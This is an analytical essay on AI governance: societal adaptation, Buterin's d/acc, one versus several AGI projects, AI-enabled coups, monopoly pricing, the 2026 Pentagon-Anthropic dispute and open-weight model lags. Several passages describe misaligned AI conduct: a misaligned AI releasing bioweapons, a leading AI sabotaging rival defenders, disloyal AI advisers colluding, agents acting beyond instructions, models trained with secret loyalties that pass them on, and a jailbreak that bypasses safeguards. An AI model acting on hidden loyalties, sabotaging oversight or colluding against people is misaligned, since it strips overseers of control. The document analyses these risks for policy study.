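### Adapting to AI that is already widespread

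*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) puts such defences into a general framework. It contrasts adaptation with "capability-modifying interventions", which limit what AI systems can do or how far their capabilities spread. These interventions become less feasible as smaller and smaller actors become able to train advanced systems. They can also fail, and they prevent beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

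Adaptation deals with a capability that is already in circulation, and it can interrupt the harm at three points. Avoidance makes a dangerous use less likely. Defence blocks or reduces the initial harm once that use has occurred. Remedy limits the damage that follows. In an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, the threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, well-maintained software might stop the intrusion, and backups might let doctors see their patients' records again the same day.

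Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control, so they don't treat adaptation as a defence against misuse alone. Remedy is limited because it requires survivors who can repair the damage, and a ruinous harm might leave none. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation in addition to limits on capabilities. They expect some adaptation to happen by default, but think that enough of it will require deliberate action and considerable investment.

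### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more ambitious programme, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) names biological, physical, cyber and information defence as the main branches, along with neurotechnology.

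He applied the idea to superintelligence in July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), published on his website. In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, then triggers them and kills almost everyone within hours. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike in this scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. The scenario also supposes that AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks people in such a world should have much better protection against disease by 2030.

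Buterin suggests that this protection could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut it by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by another factor of 3, because those people could isolate, and stronger immune defences in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give 18. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing by 18 would just about stop measles, while dividing by 10 would not.

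The estimate also assumes that everybody has the protection. Suppose that each of the three measures reaches only half of the situations in which the disease could spread, independently of the others. The factors then fall from 4, 3 and 1.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the measures together reduce transmission by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18. Measles would still spread rapidly. A dispersed defence with a large estimated effect can therefore do little if half of the defenders don't adopt it.

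Buterin argues that if such measures made an attack likely to fail even in part, an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk it. This would be deterrence without a threat of retaliation. He doesn't claim that the measures would give humanity a clean victory.

He expects defenders to eventually have a large advantage in cybersecurity. A superintelligent bug-finder would be very dangerous if only attackers had it, but if everyone had it, software developers would use it to remove flaws from their own code before release. He supports this with a trend of falling error rates in carefully written software, but the trend comes from a survey by an AI research tool, which is thin evidence for such a large claim. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. His argument is about well-maintained critical systems, and he expects other software to keep having bugs because companies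 will use cheaper programming to write more code instead of safer code.

To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone for signs of fraud. A person targeted by an attacker's very persuasive AI would then have a slightly weaker AI to advise them. Equipping everybody would take a long time, so he would settle at first for politicians, civil servants and certain company employees.

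Buterin summarises his approach as "armor the sheep" rather than hunting down all the wolves. He fears that a powerful AI could turn a central surveillance system against the people it was supposed to protect. He thinks defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he sees risk in hostility to open-source AI and in the wish to win a race against China.

He still accepts some central control alongside dispersed defences. He thinks slowing down superintelligence would be good, and that a treaty limiting the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to do it. He also says that publishing a model openly does not make it good to accelerate the most advanced capabilities.

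### Cheap attacks and slow repairs

Wide access gives capable AI to attackers as well as defenders, so whether it helps against misuse depends on which side gains more. Where attacking is easy and defending is hard, the risk of misuse by small actors can be a reason for central control.

Suppose skilled criminals disable 50 of a thousand hospitals a year. Somebody then releases an AI tool that finds a flaw in software all the hospitals use and lets anyone exploit it. If 90% of the hospitals fix the flaw in time and are then safe, but attackers disable the other 100, the release has doubled the harm. The tool makes hospitals safer overall only if more than 95% of them fix the flaw in time.

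The speed of a defence matters as much as its coverage. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but installing air filters in a country's buildings would take years, and no one can update people's immune systems remotely. Defenders are therefore likely to do better in cybersecurity than in biology, if users install the patches.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Buterin on the forum LessWrong. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he agrees that protecting potential victims is preferable where possible, but says that sometimes there is no choice. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers rather than by dressing everyone in body armour. He wants to decide case by case. In the same discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether defences arrive in time, asking why nobody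 had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with this criticism. They say that resilience requires legislation, money, early warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. A president can more easily issue an order to a few AI companies. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. But a policymaker who doubts that it will improve soon has a reason to prefer restrictions, even if they accept that well-funded resilience would work better.

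### What the biology trial and the cyber tests found

Hong and colleagues tested the importance of tacit know-how in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use large language models and a group that could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

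These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information is not the main obstacle, but they don't show that AI is of no help. Only nine people in the trial completed the sequence, too few to reveal a moderate effect. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices or more than doubled their success. Because the trial tested novices in the summer of 2025, it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do for them, and weaker evidence of what those models could do for a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

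Cyberattackers need no laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Length here means the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

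The simulated network had no security staff watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is a better guide to the danger for a neglected school or clinic than for a bank. The test also doesn't measure how much faster the same model could help a defender close the gaps. But organisations with networks like the simulated one are the least able to use such help. For them, wide access to AI is likely to bring attackers before it brings protection, unless somebody else defends them. A short period of restricted release to selected defenders could help, but it would have to reach schools and clinics as well as large technology companies.

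The trial and the tests support dispersal more strongly in cybersecurity than in biology. AI seems to have helped attackers more in cybersecurity so far, but most cyberattacks do limited harm, and defenders can repair software quickly. In biology, AI had not yet given novices a clear advantage by mid-2025, so there was less need to restrict it. If it does so later, the harm could be ruinous and slow to repair, and central control over the relevant capabilities would be easier to justify.

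### Defenders who cannot trust their own AI

All of these defences assume that the defender's own tools won't work against the defender. The AI Futures Project says ordinary cybersecurity can make this simplifying assumption because a tool like Gmail's spam filter is certainly not scheming against its user. Ordinary security also assumes that attackers have fewer resources than a state and can't overturn the legal order. The group thinks these assumptions would fail against a superintelligence, so defenders should learn from intelligence agencies, which have to secure their computers and also consider whether their own employees are working for the enemy.

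Kokotajlo raises the same problem against Buterin's loyal AI advisers. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By the time other companies could build a competent adviser, the leading company's AI can sabotage their work. It could also fund many defensive projects in public and neglect only those that would stop it. Kokotajlo adds that defences against hacking would not be enough, since France could protect its power grid perfectly and still lose to an army of robots.

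Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, is more hopeful in the same exchange. He points out that building the physical means for a takeover would take years, so a trustworthy AI that was six months behind might still be useful. Human experts could also list promising defences themselves, and become suspicious if the AI didn't propose the best of them. He sees this as a reason not to merge all AI projects, since one developer that made its AI trustworthy could protect everyone else. Kokotajlo doubts that this developer could keep up, because he expects the extra work on trustworthiness to put it more than three months behind.

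Another participant, abramdemski, notes that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data, so all the defenders' AI advisers could turn out disloyal for the same reason. Disloyal systems might also cooperate against people, although Davidson thinks one of them might prefer to make a deal with people and expose the rest.

This objection applies to superintelligence, not to a hospital that scans its software with today's models, where an error in the tool is a greater worry than a plot. Kokotajlo also does not conclude that one developer should control everything. He agrees with Buterin that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward and that hostility to open-source AI can be risky. He would like international coordination to regulate AGI development, and he says such coordination would be a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the United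 Nations Security Council is one.

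## Misuse by those who hold central control

The defences described so far protect a hospital from criminals, but they do much less to protect it from the company that supplies its AI, or from a government that gives that company orders. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of misuse covers both the company and the government, since either may use AI for its own ends, but defending against them is a different problem.

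Misuse by the many involves people who each have little power. A criminal gang, for example, has to obtain a capable model, get past its safeguards and stay ahead of the police. A company, official or government that misuses the strongest systems already controls them, and may control the safeguards and the police too. A government can also misuse a model on a larger scale than a stalker who uses it to follow one person, because it can make telephone companies hand over everybody's messages for the model to go through.

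Limiting the strongest models to one approved project might keep the gang from using them, but it would give whoever runs the project better tools than anyone else. Central control is itself the source of the danger here, so the argument for dispersal doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access, as it did for hospitals and laboratories.

### One project instead of several

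Some proposals would merge all western AGI development into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how this would affect racing, security and power. They call it a rough research note. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI.

A merged project would have no western competitor to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow separate projects without merging them. Competition can also improve safety if companies publish safety research to look responsible or customers prefer the safer product.

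Merging American AI projects could help or hurt the United States in a race with China. By pooling its chips, the United States might build a longer lead, which could allow it to pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead.

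Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether merging projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into, and the government would probably help guard it. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Some weak points increase with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several small ones combined. They think a merger is more likely to protect a model's parameters from minor thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

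They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and they give three reasons. First, it would remove competitors, so the project would have more resources and fewer outsiders would have the knowledge and motive to expose wrongdoing. Second, it would reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell their best products widely because a rival will if they don't, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Third, it would bring the project closer to the government. The president's time is limited, so a single project would get more of it than any one of several would. The project would also gain state resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to check the other.

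Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if the government can't secure several projects at once or regulate the race between them, or if an AI takeover is likely enough to outweigh everything else. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field put it. They also think that how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are.

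More projects also mean more leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each leader has a 2% chance of trying, and the leader of a lone project would succeed 80% of the time. The chance of a successful seizure is then 1.6%. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to 9.6%, so five are safer only if rivals cut each attempt's chance of success below about 16%. The case against a merger therefore depends on how well independent projects can stop one another.

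### How AI could make a coup easier

People who seize power normally need many helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the helpers' work.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 8%. If AI systems that never expose the plot replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 77%.

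Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to such a coup. One uses AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. For example, a head of state might have the armed forces install systems that obey him rather than the law. Once these systems ran enough of the weapons and surveillance, he could cancel an election without needing soldiers to enforce the decision.

A company's chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could also give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to favour that person secretly while serving customers normally in every test. A government might then buy the model and use it in its own offices. Because developers use their models to help build the next ones, the loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next. The main protection is examination by independent experts. If each group that examines the model has a 30% chance of finding the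 loyalty, five groups working independently have an 83% chance of finding it between them. A merger would reduce the chance of detection by leaving fewer such groups.

The remaining route is exclusive access, where a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons while everyone else had older models. This becomes more plausible if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months might then mean a very large lead in capability. A single project could more easily keep such a lead because it would have no competitor to match it and would not need to sell its best systems to retain customers.

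All three routes assume that the AI does what the plotter wants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did things nobody had told them to do, so a plotter in 2026 would have had good reason to doubt that his AI would obey him. Anyone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore expect fewer successful coups of this kind, but may still fear the attempts. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If central control made such an attempt possible, it might help cause the loss of control it was intended to prevent.

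### Extracting wealth through market power

A company can misuse a dominant position without seizing power. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most common harm is extractive business practices that magnify inequality, and in one of his slides Narayanan advises people to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence. Both expect AI to amplify existing social instabilities, such as job losses, worsening labour conditions and the decline of the free press. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious.

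An example shows how a monopoly extracts wealth. Suppose a hundred clinics could use an AI service that costs $20 a month per clinic to supply. The clinics value it differently, one at $1 a month, the next at $2, and so on up to $100. If many suppliers compete, the price falls to about $20 and 81 clinics buy the service. A single supplier would make the most profit by charging about $60, and only 41 clinics would buy it at that price.

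| | Competing suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $20 | $60 |
| Clinics with the service | 81 | 41 |
| Clinics' total benefit after paying | $3,240 | $820 |
| Supplier's profit | $0 | $1,640 |

The monopoly transfers $1,640 a month from the clinics to the supplier. Another $780 a month of benefit is lost because 40 clinics go without the service, though they would have paid at least what it costs to provide. If the clinics need the service to protect themselves from hackers, high prices also make misuse by the many easier.

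Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is the deals that let AI companies use journalism. They regard many of these as exploitative, because news publishers are much weaker than the companies and cannot bargain together. They suggest mandatory negotiation under a regulator's supervision. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, looks at the cloud computing that AI developers rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of this market, and he says they favour some developers when allocating compute, and sign exclusive agreements that keep out new competitors. He compares them to the American railroads, which controlled 90% of coal transport until states and Congress regulated their prices. He would require the cloud companies to treat customers equally and make their systems compatible with others', and would break them up if necessary.

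These remedies need a strong regulator but not a limit on who may have AI. They also show that concentration can arise without a nonproliferation policy. A licensing rule would probably increase concentration by keeping out new competitors, but abolishing the rule would not lower the cost of chips and data centres.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government twice used its power against a leading AI developer. The earlier case began as a contract dispute. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the Pentagon started using its Claude models in March 2025 and in September 2025 insisted on having them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

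On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 3 March Hegseth formally determined, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was too urgent to wait. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth made a parallel designation under a different procurement law, section 3252.

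Anthropic challenged both in court. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the designation under section 3252, which requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that she found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy.

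On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon fears a critical defence system might "fail to engage". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

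The Pentagon had a serious argument that armed forces need to know their equipment will work, and that a private company deciding what an elected government may do holds power voters never gave it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because it kept companies' opinions out of the chain of command. The majority's concern also resembles the problem of hidden loyalties, since whoever trains a model can limit what it will do for its buyer. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without declaring the company a risk.

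There were checks on Hegseth's power, but they were incomplete. He was on one side of the contract dispute and also decided whether the other side was a danger. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed around the beginning of September, weeks before the appeals court ruled. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic claims that Hegseth bypassed the notice and the chance to respond that the act requires, and that the majority treated these failings as harmless. The majority held that prompt notice and an opportunity to contest the decision had satisfied due process. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

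Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with other customers. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. In a single project under government control, managers who objected could have resigned, but they would have had no company that could go to court. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's point about independence. It is weaker evidence that dispersal protects the public, because a government with several suppliers can look for one that accepts its terms. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of mass surveillance without preventing the surveillance.

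### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The other case concerned access to Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, soon after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody.

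The department used its power to control exports. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that anyone who provides an export-controlled item to a foreigner abroad needs a federal licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the department's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

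The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found it and that it supposedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, says that the letter contained no details and that the government had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day and other public models can also do. This is Anthropic's version, and the government did not publish its evidence when it issued the order.

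The suspension lasted eighteen days and ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

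The order's stated purpose was to prevent misuse by the many, and no published evidence shows that officials had another motive. But it came from the same administration that was fighting Anthropic in court. When officials don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from a punishment or a favour to a competitor. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Pentagon's designations led to court rulings with public reasons, whereas the suspension ended in a private agreement that gave the government a continuing role in the company's releases.

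The episode also weakens a simple version of the argument for having several projects. The United States had several leading developers in June 2026, and within weeks the government had restricted access to the newest models of two of them. Having more developers does little to disperse the power of the government that regulates them all. Leaving the choice to developers would not have meant open access either, since Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos release to partners it chose.

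### Can a central project restrain itself?

Supporters of a merger can reply that they would design the project with checks, or that several countries could share control of it. Hadshar and Davidson list several checks. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could limit the project's ties to the government, require it to disclose its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. In a narrower design, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

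Hadshar and Davidson answer that a company sells widely and behaves well partly to survive competition, whereas a monopoly does so only while the rules last. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and have not seen a convincing design. Their objection also applies, less strongly, to several projects, because laws have to restrain private developers too. The Pentagon case shows how much damage an official can do before a court rules. Supporters of a merger still have to explain who could enforce the rules on a project stronger than its overseers. If a government could not be trusted to restrain one project, Hadshar and Davidson also have to explain why it would regulate five well.

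Power could also concentrate without a merger. If a few companies already control the chips and data centres, merging their AI projects might change little. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the extra concentration could be small, but they don't think a single project is inevitable. They say that high costs will reduce the number of developers, but that a second project can still cover its costs if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Competition lowers prices, however, so revenue would have to be that high even after the two projects had undercut each other. Hadshar and Davidson add that antitrust law works against monopolies, and that a government can get involved through defence contracts without merging projects. Even if private power does concentrate, that is no reason to add the government's power to it. Nobody has measured how much a merger would change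 an already concentrated industry.

Dispersal is hardest to defend if competition produces the monopoly it was supposed to prevent. This could happen if AI takes over AI research and the leading project pulls so far ahead that nobody can resist it. A merger agreed in advance might then be safer than a victory by whichever company happened to lead. To reduce this risk, Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight of the leader and a duty to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They would also make it sell competitors the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. This rule limits the lead in capability instead of time, so it could still work if progress became very fast.

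But enforcing the rule against the most powerful company in the world, perhaps within weeks, would require a strong central authority over AI. The rule would also give more companies copies of very capable models, so thieves would have more places to steal them from and more developers could lose control of them. If a model with a tenth of the leader's compute were dangerous, the sale would prevent a monopoly but put a dangerous model in more companies' possession.

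## How long access to AI can be restricted, and what the delay buys

A government that restricts access to AI accepts the dangers of concentrated power in order to keep dangerous capabilities away from other people. If those people get the same capabilities a few months later anyway, the government has accepted most of those dangers for little protection. The dilemma would also be somewhat weaker, because policymakers don't have to weigh dispersal against control that nobody can maintain. Whether restriction is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how quickly other developers catch up, and on whether a government can cut off something they need.

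### How far open-weight models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, access to that model can no longer be restricted, so the lag between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long restrictions currently last. The research institute Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of ability. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available on that day.

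"Not clearly better" is a generous standard, because the open-weight model only has to come out ahead in 5% of the resampled scores that represent the uncertainty in the index. When the researchers required it to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. They add that their method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

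The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The strongest open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

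Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, and estimates of its lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a shorter estimate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

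| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter standard) |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| NIST, cited by The Straits Times | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
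| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates don't show a steady trend. The lag AISI measured in hacking narrowed, while the lag Epoch AI measured in general ability grew slightly. But none of the estimates exceeds ten months, which agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a few months.

All these figures come from a time when the leading companies sold access to their models and no treaty limited training runs, so they show how long restrictions last under weak controls. A regime as strict as the one MIRI proposes might produce a much longer lag, but nobody has tried one.

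### Old capabilities and the current frontier

A four-month lag means the follower is now where the leader was four months ago. If progress is fast, the gap in capability between them can be large.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes this distinction with data from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. The distance was larger still in a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack on each. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. In tests by the security firm Irregular,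 GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nine of ten, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

The risk of misuse depends more on how soon criminals get a dangerous capability than on how far their models trail the best ones. A ransomware gang doesn't need the best model if an older one can still find flaws that a hospital hasn't fixed. The danger of losing control of a superintelligence comes first from the leading developer. A restriction might therefore fail against criminals within months and still keep the most advanced systems in a few hands. That would help only for a while, because if the leader built a system that was too dangerous for anyone to have, the next developer might be able to build one a few months later.

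### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Followers catch up partly because a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of training an equally capable one falls by a factor of r each year. The time until it costs $1 million, a thousandth as much, is

t = ln(1000) / ln(r)

The same formula with a different ratio gives the wait for developers with larger budgets.

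| Yearly fall in cost | Until $500 million | Until $100 million | Until $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 8 months | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 5 months | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Sixteenfold | 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold estimate in their draft treaty. It covers only the number of arithmetic operations needed for training, so the cost in money falls faster if chips also get cheaper. For example, if the price of an operation halved every year, the cost of training would fall sixfold each year. The sixteenfold rate is an assumed bad case for nonproliferation.

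Epoch AI's data on individual models are compatible with a wide range of rates. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took less than a sixth as many operations to train as GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, and scored higher. This implies that the computation needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took between a seventh and an eighth of the operations used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten months before, and scored slightly higher, which implies a fall of about elevenfold a year. Two pairs of models can't establish a rate, and the figures for the closed models are outside estimates. Later developers may also have learned from the earlier models' answers, which makes matching a model take less computation than being the first to reach its level.

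The last column of the table overstates how long nonproliferation can last. An attacker with $1 million does not have to wait until training costs $1 million, because one richer developer can train the model and publish it. The restriction therefore lasts only until the best-funded developer willing to publish has trained the model. If that developer can spend half as much as the leader, this takes three to eight months, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI and AISI observed.

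Once a model is published, an attacker only has to pay to run it. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

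### Uranium, encryption and chips

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on two earlier attempts to restrict a dangerous technology, including nuclear nonproliferation. They point out that nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The effort was enormous, but they consider the system at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that requirement is hard to get around. Governments also didn't have to rebuild the system every few years.

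Encryption software had no such bottleneck. When the American government tried to control it, protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of a well-known encryption algorithm, and the government eventually dropped most of its restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that Congress eventually passed covers only people who knowingly help somebody commit a crime.

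Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is closer to encryption, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the frontier within months. They expect controls to erode and governments to respond with stricter ones. A government that began by delaying a few releases might go on to ban open-weight models, require licenses for ordinary online access, and restrict where researchers can travel. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

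Each comparison fits part of AI. A trained model is a file, and a government can't recall it, just as it couldn't recall the code on the T-shirts. But the chips needed to train a frontier model are scarce physical goods, more like enriched uranium. Controls on chips are more promising than controls on files, although they affect only models that nobody has trained yet.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the "bleeding-edge chips" and the vast amounts of data that a competitive frontier model needs. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) presents this as one side of a dispute. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are more informative than an executive's opinion. They range from 4.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for seven leading Chinese open-weight models released between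 May 2025 and January 2026. Its estimates for three closed American models of 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4) are about 6 to 125 times as high, though it calls the ones for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

Export controls that kept Chinese developers short of chips could explain this, but developers may also keep open-weight models small so that they are cheap to run. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, although OpenAI had far more compute available. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the best score among the seven Chinese models rose from 142 to 148 on Epoch AI's index, while the size of the largest training run grew by less than half. If a chip shortage was holding these developers back, it limited the size of their training runs much more than it limited their progress.

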